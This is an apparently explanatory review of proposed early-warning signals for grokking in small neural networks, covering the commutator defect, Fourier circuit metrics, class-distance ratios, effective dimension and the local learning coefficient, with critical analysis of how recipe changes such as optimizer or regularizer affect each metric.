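Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, used the defect to study modular arithmetic, and *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, also by Xu, extended it to two other tasks. Let g_A(θ) be the gradient on batch A at weights θ. The two orders give

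θ_AB = θ − ηg_A(θ) − ηg_B(θ − ηg_A(θ)),

θ_BA = θ − ηg_B(θ) − ηg_A(θ − ηg_B(θ)),

and the defect is the distance between them, divided by the lengths of the two steps:

D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ ‖ηg_B‖).

Xu takes the median defect over several random pairs of batches, five per measurement in the later paper. Each pair requires four forward and backward passes. The baseline is the median of the first three measurements in the run. The alarm fires when the defect exceeds both ten times this baseline and a fixed floor of 20.

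Xu trained all the networks with AdamW, but the defect formula uses plain gradient steps with η = 0.001. The defect therefore describes the loss surface at the current weights, not the effect of AdamW's updates. A team that switched to Muon could compute it the same way, but the result would not show whether Muon's steps interfere with one another.

The defect can also rise when the curvature stays the same. After a small step −ηg_A, the gradient on batch B changes by about −ηH_B g_A, where H_B is the Hessian for that batch. Applying this to both orders gives

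D ≈ ‖H_B g_A − H_A g_B‖ / (‖g_A‖ ‖g_B‖).

Suppose both gradients shrink to a twentieth of their size while the Hessians stay fixed. The numerator also shrinks to a twentieth, but the denominator shrinks to one four-hundredth, so the defect rises 20-fold, enough to meet the alarm's tenfold condition.

How often this happens depends on the loss function. Under mean-squared error, the gradients vanish as the network fits its training examples, but the Hessian generally does not, so fitting alone can raise the defect. Under cross-entropy, growing confidence shrinks both the gradients and the Hessian, which largely offsets the effect. A team that changes the loss function should log the gradient norms next to the defect to see which of the two has moved. The rescaling objection applies here too, because rescaling the layers changes both the gradients and the Hessian.

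### How much warning the defect gives

Xu tested the alarm on three kinds of task. In modular arithmetic, a small transformer learned operations such as addition and multiplication modulo 97. In SCAN, the network translated commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In the Dyck task, it read a string of parentheses and gave the nesting depth at each position, after training on only 50 strings.

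Xu varied the learning rate and, for each task, fitted a power law relating the lead time to the step at which the network grokked.

| Task | Architecture | Runs in the fit | Fitted lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular arithmetic | Encoder | 43 | Proportional to t^1.27 |
| SCAN | Encoder and decoder | 11 | 0.149 × t^1.18 |
| Dyck | Decoder | 14 | 0.239 × t^1.13 |

Because the exponents are above 1, the lead time is a larger fraction of the run when grokking takes longer. In the slowest SCAN run, the alarm fired at step 3,000 and the network grokked at step 115,000, which Xu describes as a 97% advance warning.

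But the alarm gives little indication of when grokking will happen. In the SCAN runs, it always fired between steps 700 and 3,000, while grokking happened anywhere between steps 1,700 and 115,000. Three networks whose alarms fired at step 1,000 grokked at steps 1,800, 7,200 and 14,500. When an alarm always fires early, the lead time in slow runs nearly equals the grokking step, so a close fit between the two is almost guaranteed.

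The power law also fails in slow runs. For the SCAN run that grokked at step 115,000, it gives a lead time of about 140,000 steps, which would put the alarm 25,000 steps before training began. A team cannot use the formula alone to forecast grokking, because it requires the grokking step as an input.

Some networks grokked without a detected onset. Of the 13 SCAN runs, 12 grokked but only 11 had a detected onset. Four modular arithmetic operations grokked at all six learning rates. With three random seeds each, that should make 72 runs, but only 43 had a detectable onset and entered the fit. High learning rates probably explain many of the missing onsets. The highest defect in a run fell from about 10,000 at the lowest learning rate to between 20 and 60 at the highest, which leaves little room above the alarm's floor of 20.

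The defect also rose in networks that never generalized. On two harder operations it reached 30 to 50 times its baseline, well past the tenfold condition, and it rose by a similar amount in runs without weight decay. In the networks that grokked, it eventually reached at least 513 times its baseline, but early in training the two groups overlapped. Xu concludes that a rising defect shows the loss surface is changing, not that the network will generalize. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* reports no false positives among six runs without weight decay, on the grounds that none of them grokked. Counting false alarms requires knowing whether the alarm fired in those runs.

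### Interventions on the defect

Xu also tried to raise or suppress the defect directly. Some runs received kicks along the direction in which the two orders of steps differed, and others received random noise. In a third group, Xu kept only the part of the gradient that lay along the few directions in which the weights had moved most during an earlier run.

| Intervention | Modular arithmetic | SCAN | Dyck |
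|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | About 3,200 steps | 9,500 to 17,500 steps | About 2,900 steps |
| Kicks | No change | Did not grok | About 1,500 steps |
| Noise | No change | About 8,500 steps | About 40% faster |
| Projection | Did not grok at full strength | About 28,500 steps | About 4,500 steps |

The paper describes the SCAN result with noise as a 32% speedup over the fastest ordinary run. But that run took 9,500 steps, so the speedup was only about 11%.

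Suppressing most of the gradient slowed or prevented grokking on every task, but this is weak evidence about the defect because, in modular arithmetic, projecting the gradient fully onto 16 random directions also prevented grokking. Partial projections are more informative. Removing 75% of the gradient outside the learned directions delayed grokking by 20 to 25%, while partial projections onto random directions had almost no effect. This suggests that grokking depends on particular directions the network had not yet used much, but a projection changes far more than the defect. Kicks and noise also move the weights directly, so they could speed up learning for reasons unrelated to the defect.

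### The path of the weights

Xu's other signal comes from the path the weights take during training. At each checkpoint, Xu records the change in each attention weight from its starting value, then applies principal component analysis to all the checkpoints so far. The first principal component is the direction that accounts for the largest share of the variation. A high share means the weights have moved nearly along a straight line.

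In one run on the Dyck task, this share peaked at step 600 and then declined, and the network grokked at step 2,900. Xu reports that the decline also comes before grokking in modular arithmetic. On SCAN, the share kept rising after the network grokked. An alarm triggered by a falling share would have given 2,300 steps of warning in the Dyck run and none on SCAN.

Xu suggests that SCAN's encoder may settle first and hide later changes in the decoder. But the SCAN runs also used a different task and a learning rate of 0.0001 instead of 0.001, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference reversed the order.

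### What "architecture-agnostic" covers

*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* calls the commutator defect a "robust, architecture-agnostic" warning signal. The evidence covers encoders, decoders and a combination of the two, but all are small transformers, with about 150,000 to 1.5 million parameters, and each architecture is tested on only one kind of task. The claim does not extend to convolutional networks or MLPs, and the missed onsets show that even a change of learning rate can make the signal fail.

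The rest of the recipe varied much less. Every run on SCAN and Dyck that tested the alarm used AdamW with weight decay of 1 and the same gradient clipping. The earlier paper adds two modular-arithmetic runs with weight decay of 0.1, a third layer and a much lower learning rate. The defect rose before grokking in both. Neither paper tests SGD or Muon. A team that changes its optimizer can still compute the defect, but has no evidence that a tenfold rise, or the floor of 20, would mean the same thing.

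## Circuit metrics

Circuit metrics measure how far a known internal algorithm has formed in the network. They are more specific than curvature or weight norm, which can change during many kinds of learning. The best-studied circuit metrics track the Fourier circuit for modular addition.

### Addition by rotation

The Fourier circuit works like a clock face. For addition modulo 12, each number n is at an angle of 30n degrees. Adding 10 and 5 means adding their angles, 300° and 150°. The total, 450°, points in the same direction as 90°, the angle for 3.

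A network can do this by storing each number as the cosine and sine of its angle and using the identities

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y,

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.

For 300° and 150°, these give 0 and 1, the cosine and sine of 90°. The logit of each possible answer is the cosine of the angle between that answer and the total. The right answer gets cos 0° = 1, but 4 is only 30° away and gets 0.87.

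The network widens the gap by repeating the calculation at other frequencies. At frequency k, the number n is at an angle of 30kn degrees, so at frequency 5 neighboring numbers are 150° apart.

| Possible answer to 10 + 5 | Frequency 1 | Frequency 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 1 or 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

With one frequency, the right answer leads its closest rival by 0.13. With two, it leads by 1.

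Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found this algorithm in a one-layer transformer trained with AdamW on 30% of the table for addition modulo 113. The network relied on five "key frequencies" out of 56 possible ones. Removing those five from the logits reduced its performance to chance. Removing everything else cut the loss by 70%, which is strong evidence that the circuit produced the network's answers.

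### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues turned these two removals into progress measures. Both first split the logits, over all pairs of inputs, into waves of different frequencies. The restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies remain, so it falls as the Fourier circuit becomes able to solve the task alone. The excluded loss is the training loss after removing the key frequencies. Memorized answers spread across all frequencies, so removing five of them barely affects a network that has only memorized. The excluded loss rises as the network comes to depend on the Fourier circuit.

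They also used the Gini coefficient to measure Fourier concentration, which is how much a few frequencies dominate a weight matrix. The coefficient is 0 when all frequencies are equally strong and approaches 1 when one frequency dominates.

| Steps | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Fourier concentration | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | Nearly flat | High |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Rises slowly | High |
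| 9,400 to 14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Rises sharply | Drops |

The excluded loss began to rise up to 8,000 steps before the test loss dropped. Fourier concentration rose mostly alongside the drop, so it would have worked better as confirmation than as a warning. Four more runs with other random seeds went through the same phases at different times. In a run without weight decay, the network never generalized and the excluded loss did not rise, so an alarm based on that loss would correctly have stayed off.

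However, researchers drew these curves after training had finished. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that researchers usually derive progress measures by analyzing the finished network, then apply them to earlier checkpoints. The key frequencies also vary with the random seed, so a team watching a live run would not know which to remove. One of the extra runs used frequencies 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53.

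Nanda and colleagues suggest avoiding this by removing each of the 56 frequencies in turn and tracking the highest resulting loss. They report broadly similar curves. A team using this method no longer needs to know which frequencies the solution uses, but it still has to know that the solution uses frequencies. It also needs an alarm threshold, which Nanda and colleagues don't set. They note that they have no general way to predict when the transition will happen.

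### A different regularizer

Nanda and colleagues also replaced weight decay with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. All six dropout networks they analyzed reached a test accuracy of about 99.6% or higher, but their embeddings had Gini coefficients of only 0.19 to 0.26. The 21 networks with weight decay in the same comparison had coefficients between 0.55 and 0.80. A monitor with an alarm threshold of 0.5 would have detected all the networks with weight decay but none of those with dropout.

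The dropout networks still used the Fourier method, but with five to nine key frequencies instead of two to five. Cosines at these frequencies explained 71 to 89% of the variation in their logits. The matrix that maps neurons to logits was also less concentrated under dropout (0.45 to 0.56) than under weight decay (0.68 to 0.91), though the gap was smaller than for the embedding. Measuring only the embedding therefore understated how much of the circuit was present. Nanda and colleagues suspect that dropout forces the network to keep redundant copies of what it computes, and that these networks may also have needed more training.

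### A different architecture

Manir and Rupa measured concentration as the share of the embedding's Fourier energy in its five strongest frequencies. After grokking, this share was 98.5% in a transformer, 74.7% in a GELU MLP and 75.6% in a ReLU MLP. If the energy were spread evenly over the 49 frequencies for modulus 97, including zero, any five would hold about 10%. All three embeddings were therefore far from random, but an alarm set at 90% would have fired only for the transformer.

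Manir and Rupa suggest that attention makes the solution sparser. Their comparison cannot show this, because they trained the transformer with AdamW and the MLPs with SGD, and ran each network only once. The transformer's top five frequencies also included frequency zero, the average of all the embeddings. This average is the same for every number, so it cannot help the network tell numbers apart. A team using this score should leave out frequency zero.

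How a network receives its inputs can matter even more. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compared MLPs that learn an embedding with MLPs that receive each number as a separate on-off input. MLPs with on-off inputs and one hidden layer used essentially every available frequency (29 for modulus 59). Adding a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer reduced this to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

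Earlier theoretical work showed that using every frequency gives the right answer the largest possible lead in one-layer networks, so it is not a sign of poor learning. McCracken and colleagues prove that far fewer frequencies are enough for a reasonable lead, and that this number grows in proportion to the logarithm of the modulus. The number of frequencies in their experiments closely followed this logarithmic growth. A score based on the top five frequencies should therefore tend to fall as the modulus grows, even if the networks learn equally well.

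### Clock and pizza

Networks with the same frequencies can combine them differently. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls the algorithm described above the clock and contrasts it with another, the pizza. The clock multiplies cosines and sines to add the angles, while the pizza averages the two points to get a point inside the circle and then doubles that point's angle.

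In the example, 10 and 5 sit at 300° and 150°. Their average lies at 225°, and doubling gives 450°, or 90°, which is again the position of 3. But the average is only 0.26 from the center, compared with 0.97 for 1 + 2, which has the same answer. The pizza's logits shrink by this distance:

logit = |cos((x − y)/2)| · cos(x + y − z),

where x and y are the angles of the inputs and z is the angle of the possible answer. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives the same formula and notes that a clock's logits lack the first factor. When the inputs sit on opposite sides of the circle, their average is at the center and that frequency gives no information about the sum. Other frequencies have to make up for it. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a pizza network's embedding, it got 32.8% of the answers right, and with three circles it got 91.4%. A clock network with three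 circles got 100%.

The architecture largely determined which algorithm a network learned. Zhong and colleagues varied a parameter that blends ordinary attention with constant attention, which weights both inputs equally. Networks with mostly constant attention usually learned the pizza algorithm, and those with mostly ordinary attention usually learned the clock algorithm, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed more ordinary attention to switch to the clock algorithm.

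An embedding score can't be used to distinguish the two, since both arrange the numbers in circles. The restricted loss is computed from only the waves at the key frequencies. For a pizza, this replaces the shrinking factor for every pair with its average, about 0.64. The restricted version could then do well on pairs that the full network still gets wrong, and the loss would overstate the network's progress.

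Many networks had neither a clean clock nor a clean pizza. Only 34.31% of the one-layer transformers that reached 100% validation accuracy met the study's standard for circular embeddings. The share was between 6% and 12% for networks with two to four layers. The standard required the embedding's first four principal components to match single cosine waves almost perfectly. Failing it does not rule out a Fourier solution, because some of the other embeddings formed Lissajous-like curves, which can result from combining waves of different frequencies. Still, a monitor that required clean circles would have missed most of these networks.

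McCracken and colleagues later disputed that the clock and the pizza are different algorithms. They describe both as versions of one procedure, which they compare to the Chinese remainder theorem. That theorem lets us recover a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. In a network, each frequency narrows down the answer in a similar way. In the earlier example, frequency 1 favors 2, 3 and 4, and frequency 5 favors 3, 8 and 10, so only 3 is in both sets.

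In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) reexamined trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. They grouped the first-layer neurons by frequency and plotted the inputs to each group. A true clock should produce a ring, because it places every sum on the edge of a circle. Both the supposed clock and the pizza produced a filled disc, with two dimensions explaining over 99% of the variation. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

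The networks can share a first step and still differ in their outputs, as Zhong and colleagues measured. On a score from 0 to 1 for how little the right answer's logit depends on the distance between the inputs, their example pizza got 0.17 and their example clock 0.85. For a monitor, where a metric is measured in the network matters more than the name of the algorithm. A metric based on the frequencies of first-layer neurons has a good chance of working for both networks, while one based on the clock's output formula does not.

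### A different optimizer

Wang compared Fourier concentration in the embeddings of models trained with Muon and with AdamW. The score was an inverse participation ratio, usually defined as the sum of the squared shares of energy at each frequency. It is 1 if all the energy is at one frequency and 1/49, or about 0.02, if 49 frequencies have equal shares.

Suppose a team calibrates its monitor on AdamW runs and sets the alarm threshold at 0.05. The table shows what would happen at the end of training, averaged over four runs.

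| Optimizer | Concentration | Alarm at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.085 | Fires |
| Muon | 0.022 | Silent |
| Muon without scaling | 0.025 | Silent |
| Muon without scaling, one Newton–Schulz round | 0.069 | Fires |

Networks generalized under both AdamW and Muon, but the alarm would not fire under Muon. Lowering the threshold would hardly help, because Muon's score is about the same as a random embedding's. The alarm would fire for a version of Muon with a single Newton–Schulz round, which only roughly orthogonalizes the updates. In a separate comparison, six of eight networks trained with that version lost the solution after first reaching 95% accuracy, and accuracy fell as low as 23 to 38%. The alarm would therefore have detected these fragile solutions but not the stable ones that full Muon produced.

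Wang interprets the low score, together with Muon's lower singular values, as evidence of a different solution. To rule out that Muon had left the embedding unchanged, Wang measured how far the embedding had moved from its starting values. The distance was about equal to the embedding's original length under every optimizer. However, weight decay would produce the same distance if it shrank the embedding almost to zero without changing its pattern, so the test cannot distinguish a newly learned embedding from a shrunken random one.

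A network could add correctly even with a random embedding. Wang's embeddings have 128 dimensions for 97 numbers, so the next layer can in principle recover each number separately, much as if each had its own on-off input. The Fourier structure could then be in the hidden matrices, which Muon trained, or the network could use every frequency, like the MLPs that McCracken and colleagues studied. In either case, the embedding score would be low. To tell what the Muon networks had learned, one would need to examine individual neurons, for which Wang calls the score a coarse proxy.

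AdamW trained the embeddings in both sets of runs, so the difference must have come indirectly, from hidden matrices trained by different optimizers. A recipe that also applied Muon to the embedding might give a different result. Wang used one small transformer. The scores describe the end of training, so they do not show how much warning the alarm would give, even under AdamW.

Manir and Rupa concluded that sparse Fourier representations are a universal property of networks that grok modular addition. Their evidence came from three networks, all trained with weight decay and none with Muon. The dropout and Muon results contradict the claim for embeddings. The evidence still fits the weaker claim that networks usually solve modular addition with waves, but that the number of waves depends on the recipe.

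### A task with almost no warning

A circuit metric may give little warning even when it is based on the right solution. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, adapted the restricted and excluded losses to parity matching, the task of determining whether two numbers from 0 to 47 have the same parity. Their network was an MLP with four hidden layers, trained with AdamW and a weight decay of 5.

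The answers form a checkerboard over the grid of input pairs, so Lin and Wang did not have to search a finished network for key frequencies. They computed the restricted loss after keeping only the checkerboard part of the logits and the logits' overall average, and the excluded loss after removing the checkerboard part.

In all four runs examined, the restricted loss stayed near chance for almost the whole plateau and began to fall only about 50 steps before the test loss did. With measurements every 25 steps, that is a lead of about two measurements, in runs with plateaus of at least 5,000 steps. The excluded loss kept falling and rose only around the time the network generalized. The checkerboard pattern was nearly absent from the last hidden layer until then, so the network does not seem to have been building it there unnoticed.

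The choice of runs may have contributed to this. Lin and Wang selected runs with a long plateau followed by a sharp rise, and only 105 of 1,000 qualified. Circuit metrics might give more warning in networks that improve more gradually. But the modular-addition network also had a long plateau and a sharp rise, and its excluded loss began to change thousands of steps before the rise. A circuit metric's lead time on one task is therefore a poor guide to its lead time on another.

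The network's response to weight decay changed during the parity-matching plateau. Lin and Wang raised or lowered weight decay for 500 steps at different points in training, then restored it and recorded when the network generalized. Early in the plateau, the size of the change had no consistent effect. From about 4,000 steps before the network reached 90% test accuracy, larger increases made it generalize earlier and larger decreases made it generalize later. This signal appeared much earlier than the one from restricted loss, but mapping it for one run took 3,310 additional training branches. It also required waiting to see when each branch generalized, so it could not be used in this form to monitor a run live.

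### The price of knowing the solution

Alarms from circuit metrics are the easiest to interpret. If the excluded loss rises, the network has come to depend on the frequencies that the researchers removed, and they can check this by seeing which answers go wrong. Weight norms and sharpness measurements do not provide that kind of explanation.

To build a circuit metric, someone must first work out how the network solves the task. Nanda and colleagues say that their analysis took substantial manual effort and that their measures apply only to small networks on one task. Researchers have also identified some circuits in language models, such as induction heads, which help a model continue repeated text. But a team that understands a skill well enough to build a circuit metric can usually write an ordinary test for it. The metric's main benefit is then earlier warning, which was up to 8,000 steps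 for modular addition and about 50 for parity matching.

After a recipe change, the team can train one network to completion and repeat the removal test. If removing the key frequencies still ruins the network's answers, the circuit is still in use and the team can set a new threshold. If not, the metric needs a new analysis. The test can't be used for a trait such as ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins, because nobody had identified a circuit for it.

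## Representation and complexity metrics

Circuit metrics work only when someone knows the network's algorithm. Other metrics track general properties, such as how cleanly the activations separate the possible answers, or how many weight settings near the current one do equally well. A team can compute these without reverse-engineering the network, so it could keep using them even if a new recipe led to a different solution. But the recipe can still change a metric's level, and sometimes whether it rises or falls during training.

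### Distances between and within classes

A network that can add modulo 97 should treat 50 + 60 and 6 + 7 alike, since both give 13. Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, turned this idea into the inter/intra-class distance ratio. A class is the set of inputs with the same answer. For each held-out input x, φ(x) is the activation vector just before the output layer, and μ_c is the average of these vectors over class c. The ratio is

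ILDR is the average squared distance between class means, over all pairs of classes, divided by the average squared distance between each example's representation and its class mean. The second average is taken within each class and then across classes.

Suppose one class has activations 1 and 3 and another has 7 and 9. The class averages are 2 and 8, so the numerator is 36, the denominator is 1 and the ratio is 36. If one class instead had 1 and 7 and the other had 3 and 9, the ratio would be 4/9. Doubling every activation leaves the ratio unchanged, so ILDR avoids the scale problem that affects the weight norm.

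ILDR depends on the number of examples. With n examples per class, the class averages differ by chance, so even activations unrelated to the answer give a ratio of about 2/(n − 1). Golwala used up to 1,500 examples, or about 15 per class for modulus 97, which gives 0.14. With 30 per class it would be 0.07. The alarm fires when ILDR exceeds 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. If the classes have not yet separated at that step, a larger sample lowers the baseline, so less real separation triggers the alarm.

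Golwala compared ILDR with two other alarms in one-layer transformers learning multiplication modulo 97. The norm alarm fires when the weight norm falls below 75% of its value at step 3,000. The slow-gradient alarm averages the gradient over roughly the last 100 steps and fires when the size of this average falls below half its value at step 3,000. The event to be predicted is held-out accuracy rising above 95%. Measurements were taken every 100 steps. The table gives lead times over eight random seeds.

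| Alarm | Mean lead in steps | Range | Runs with a positive lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILDR | 950 ± 250 | 500 to 1,300 | 8 of 8 |
| Weight norm | −450 ± 200 | −900 to −200 | 0 of 8 |
| Slow gradient | −1,862 ± 3,532 | −6,500 to 2,300 | 3 of 8 |

All three early slow-gradient alarms fired at step 3,100, the first measurement after the baseline, so they may reflect an unusually high baseline rather than the approach of generalization. The norm alarm's lag depends partly on its threshold, because an alarm set at 90% of the baseline would fire earlier. Golwala chose the thresholds from a sweep on one seed and then kept them fixed.

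The norm alarm can fire before a model generalizes. Golwala also trained a two-layer transformer to combine two reorderings of five objects into one, a task with 120 possible answers. ILDR's alarm fired at step 5,400 and the norm alarm at step 7,600, and the model generalized at step 20,200, so the norm alarm led by 12,600 steps. The paper's discussion puts the norm signal near step 12,500, which is close to its lead time, not to the step at which it fired. This was a single run, but it contradicts the paper's general claim that the norm lags.

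### When the baseline comes too late

ILDR gave no advance warning when Golwala increased the training data. With 40% of the table, the network generalized at step 3,000 and the alarm fired at step 3,500. With 50%, both happened at step 3,100. Golwala attributes this to representations and accuracy improving together when data is plentiful. But the alarm rule takes its baseline at step 3,000 and cannot fire before step 3,100, so it would have given no advance warning in either run, however the representations changed.

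A faster recipe would cause the same failure. Wang's Muon runs reached 95% held-out accuracy, on average, more than 1,000 steps before this alarm would have a baseline. A team could instead measure the baseline when training accuracy first reaches 99%, but it would then have to choose the threshold again.

The lead time also depends on how the recipe changes after the alarm. In three runs, Golwala cut the decay coefficient from 1 to 0.1 when the alarm fired. The networks then took another 11,600 steps on average to generalize, compared with 900 when the coefficient stayed at 1. Cutting the learning rate tenfold instead kept two of three networks from generalizing within 20,000 steps. Golwala takes this as suggestive evidence that ILDR tracks a condition underlying generalization. However, weaker decay and a lower learning rate can delay generalization regardless of what triggers the change,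 and Golwala did not test the same changes at other times.

Even with a fixed recipe, the alarm predicts timing poorly. In five runs, held-out accuracy 200 steps after the alarm ranged from 7% to 99%.

ILDR can be computed without knowing the algorithm a network learns, but it requires labeled held-out data. A team with those labels can already measure held-out accuracy, so ILDR's main benefit, like that of circuit metrics, is earlier warning. All the networks were transformers trained with AdamW at a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay coefficient of 1, except for changes made after an alarm. Golwala doesn't report a false-alarm rate.

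### Effective dimension

The effective dimension of a layer measures how many directions its activations use, and it requires no labels. To compute it, one records the activations for a set of inputs and finds the eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … of their covariance matrix, which are the variances along its principal components. *Reproducible macroscopic dynamics in a closed-loop human-AI learning system* (2026) uses two formulas. With p_j as the share of the variance along component j, they are

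participation ratio = (Σλ_j)² / Σλ_j²,

effective rank = exp(−Σ p_j ln p_j).

The participation ratio and the effective rank are both 10 for ten equal eigenvalues. If one direction has 90% of the variance and ten others have 1% each, the participation ratio is 1.2 and the effective rank is 1.7, so a threshold set for one doesn't fit the other.

Effective dimension could plausibly fall during grokking, because a network has to keep many unrelated inputs apart to memorize them, while a Fourier circuit with five frequencies can work in ten dimensions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) tracked a related entropy score, computed on 512 training inputs, in five one-layer transformers learning arithmetic modulo 97. The score was about 0.75 to 0.80 while the networks memorized, started falling around step 200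 and kept falling until they generalized. Since the fall began as soon as memorization ended, its start is little help in predicting when a network will generalize, and a team would need to set a threshold on the score itself.

These runs also used AdamW with a weight decay coefficient of 1. A network that uses every Fourier frequency, like the MLPs with on-off inputs in the previous section, might show a much smaller fall when it generalizes, because its solution needs many more dimensions.

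The measured dimension also depends on how the activations are processed. If a layer has two uncorrelated neurons with variances of 100 and 1, the participation ratio is 1.02. Standardizing each neuron to a variance of 1 first, as the human-AI study did, raises the ratio to 2. That study also kept only 64 principal components, so its effective dimension could not exceed 64. Similarly, a measurement from 512 inputs cannot exceed 511 dimensions, which matters for wide layers.

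Papers also use "effective rank" for a property of the weights. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) computes it as (Σσ)²/Σσ², where the σ are a weight matrix's singular values. Muon's orthogonalized updates could raise this score without changing the dimension of the activations.

### The local learning coefficient

Sharpness describes how steeply the loss rises around a minimum. The local learning coefficient (LLC) describes how quickly the volume of good weight settings shrinks as the standard for "good" gets stricter. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, consider the volume V(ε) of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For small ε, apart from a possible logarithmic factor,

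V(ε) ∝ ε^λ,

and the exponent λ is the LLC. For the loss w₁² + w₂², λ is 1, so halving ε halves the volume. For w₁²w₂⁴, λ is 1/4, so halving ε removes only 16% of it. A lower LLC means that the network has fewer effective parameters, because many changes to the weights barely affect the loss.

The exact LLC does not have sharpness's rescaling problem. In the earlier two-weight example, two equivalent minima had very different sharpness, but the LLC is 1/2 at both because the loss rises in one direction and stays flat along a curve.

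The LLC comes from singular learning theory, a Bayesian account of models in which many weight settings compute the same function. In this theory, the probability that n training examples assign to a region of weights is roughly proportional to

e^(−nL) n^(−λ),

where L is the lowest loss in the region. If two regions fit 1,000 examples equally well, the one whose LLC is lower by 1 is about 1,000 times as probable. This suggests that a network should move from a memorizing solution to a generalizing one with a lower LLC. But Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, point out that gradient descent need not behave like this Bayesian model. The theory ranks the solutions without predicting when a network will move between them.

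Nobody can measure V(ε) directly in a large network. Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC by starting at a checkpoint and taking noisy gradient steps, with a force of strength γ that pulls the weights back toward the checkpoint. The estimate is

(n / ln n) × (average loss along these steps − loss at the checkpoint).

With 1,000 training examples, the first factor is 145. If the noise raises the average loss from 0.02 to 0.10, the estimate is 11.6.

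The estimates depend heavily on the sampling settings. When Cullen and colleagues changed only γ and the sampler's step size on the same trained network, the estimates varied by orders of magnitude. They recommend keeping the settings fixed in any comparison, which may be hard across recipes. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) reports different settings for each of three experiments, with γ between 1 and 5 and between 400 and 2,000 sampling steps, because the estimates needed tuning to be numerically stable. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) criticizes the pull toward the checkpoint as ad hoc and proposes measuring local volume from a few samples instead.

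The LLC is also difficult to use as a training monitor because it is defined at a minimum, and most checkpoints are not at one. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, shows that the estimate is negative on a straight slope, although the exponent λ cannot be negative. This happens because the sampler moves downhill, so the average loss over its samples is lower than the checkpoint's loss.

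The variance of the loss can be used instead and requires no reference loss, but random batches add noise to it. In five small networks trained on handwritten digits, this noise made up an estimated 77.5% of the raw variance at epoch 40. After Cai subtracted the noise, the measure fell until mid-training and then rose in every network. Without the correction, it fell between epochs 40 and 100. An alarm set for a rising value could therefore trigger or not depending only on how the team handled batch noise.

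### How the LLC behaves during learning

Cullen and colleagues tracked the LLC, estimated from training data alone, over 100 runs on addition modulo 53 in two-layer networks that square their hidden activations. The LLC peaked after the networks had memorized, then fell as validation accuracy rose. The trace of the Hessian, which sums the curvature in all directions, followed the same pattern until the networks had generalized. The trace then rose while the LLC kept falling, so the two would give opposite signals late in training. The study set no alarm threshold and reported no lead times.

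The appropriate threshold would depend on the architecture. Cullen and colleagues derive a reference value of K(3p − 1)/2 for a generalizing network with K hidden neurons and modulus p. For p = 53, this is about 40,400 with 512 neurons and 80,900 with 1,024. Their estimates also grew in proportion to width, even though networks of every width generalized.

Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier with SGD and found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all lowered the local learning coefficient (LLC) and raised test accuracy. This supports the LLC as a measure of complexity, but it also means that an alarm based on the LLC needs a new threshold when the learning rate changes.

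Even the direction in which the LLC changes depends on the task. *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* describes how, in deep linear networks, which have no activation functions, sudden drops in loss coincide with sudden increases in the LLC. These networks add structure as they learn, while a grokking network replaces a complex solution with a simpler one. An alarm triggered only by the fall in LLC seen in grokking would miss the transitions in a deep linear network.

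### A comparison of 53 measures

*Tracking Training Phases in Compositional Learning with Task-Agnostic Measures*, an ICML 2026 paper, compares 53 measures that don't require a known algorithm and uses a hidden Markov model to test how well each one recovers the phases of training. This model assumes that training passes through a few hidden states, each with its own typical range of values, and assigns every checkpoint to one of them.

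*Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had earlier fitted such models to 14 weight statistics from 40 runs per task. On modular addition, the L2 norm fell by 1.68 standard deviations when the fastest runs left the first state. It fell by 0.59 or 2.08 in slower runs, so a larger fall did not mean faster learning.

The states also depended on the recipe. An image classifier followed the same path through them in all 40 runs. When Hu and colleagues removed batch normalization and residual connections (shortcuts that carry activations past a layer), the path varied with the random seed. Adding normalization to a network that normally groks greatly shortened the delay between memorization and generalization. A model fitted under one recipe may therefore describe states that do not occur under another.

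The ICML comparison used modular addition and a multilingual version of it, in which the amount of data per language controls how closely the transitions follow one another. Prediction entropy (the uncertainty in the network's outputs), effective dimension and the LLC were most consistently among the best measures. When the transitions overlapped, all 53 measures recovered the phases less well. The hidden Markov model also recovered them less well when it was fitted to validation accuracy itself, so part of the problem probably lies in that model rather than in the measures.

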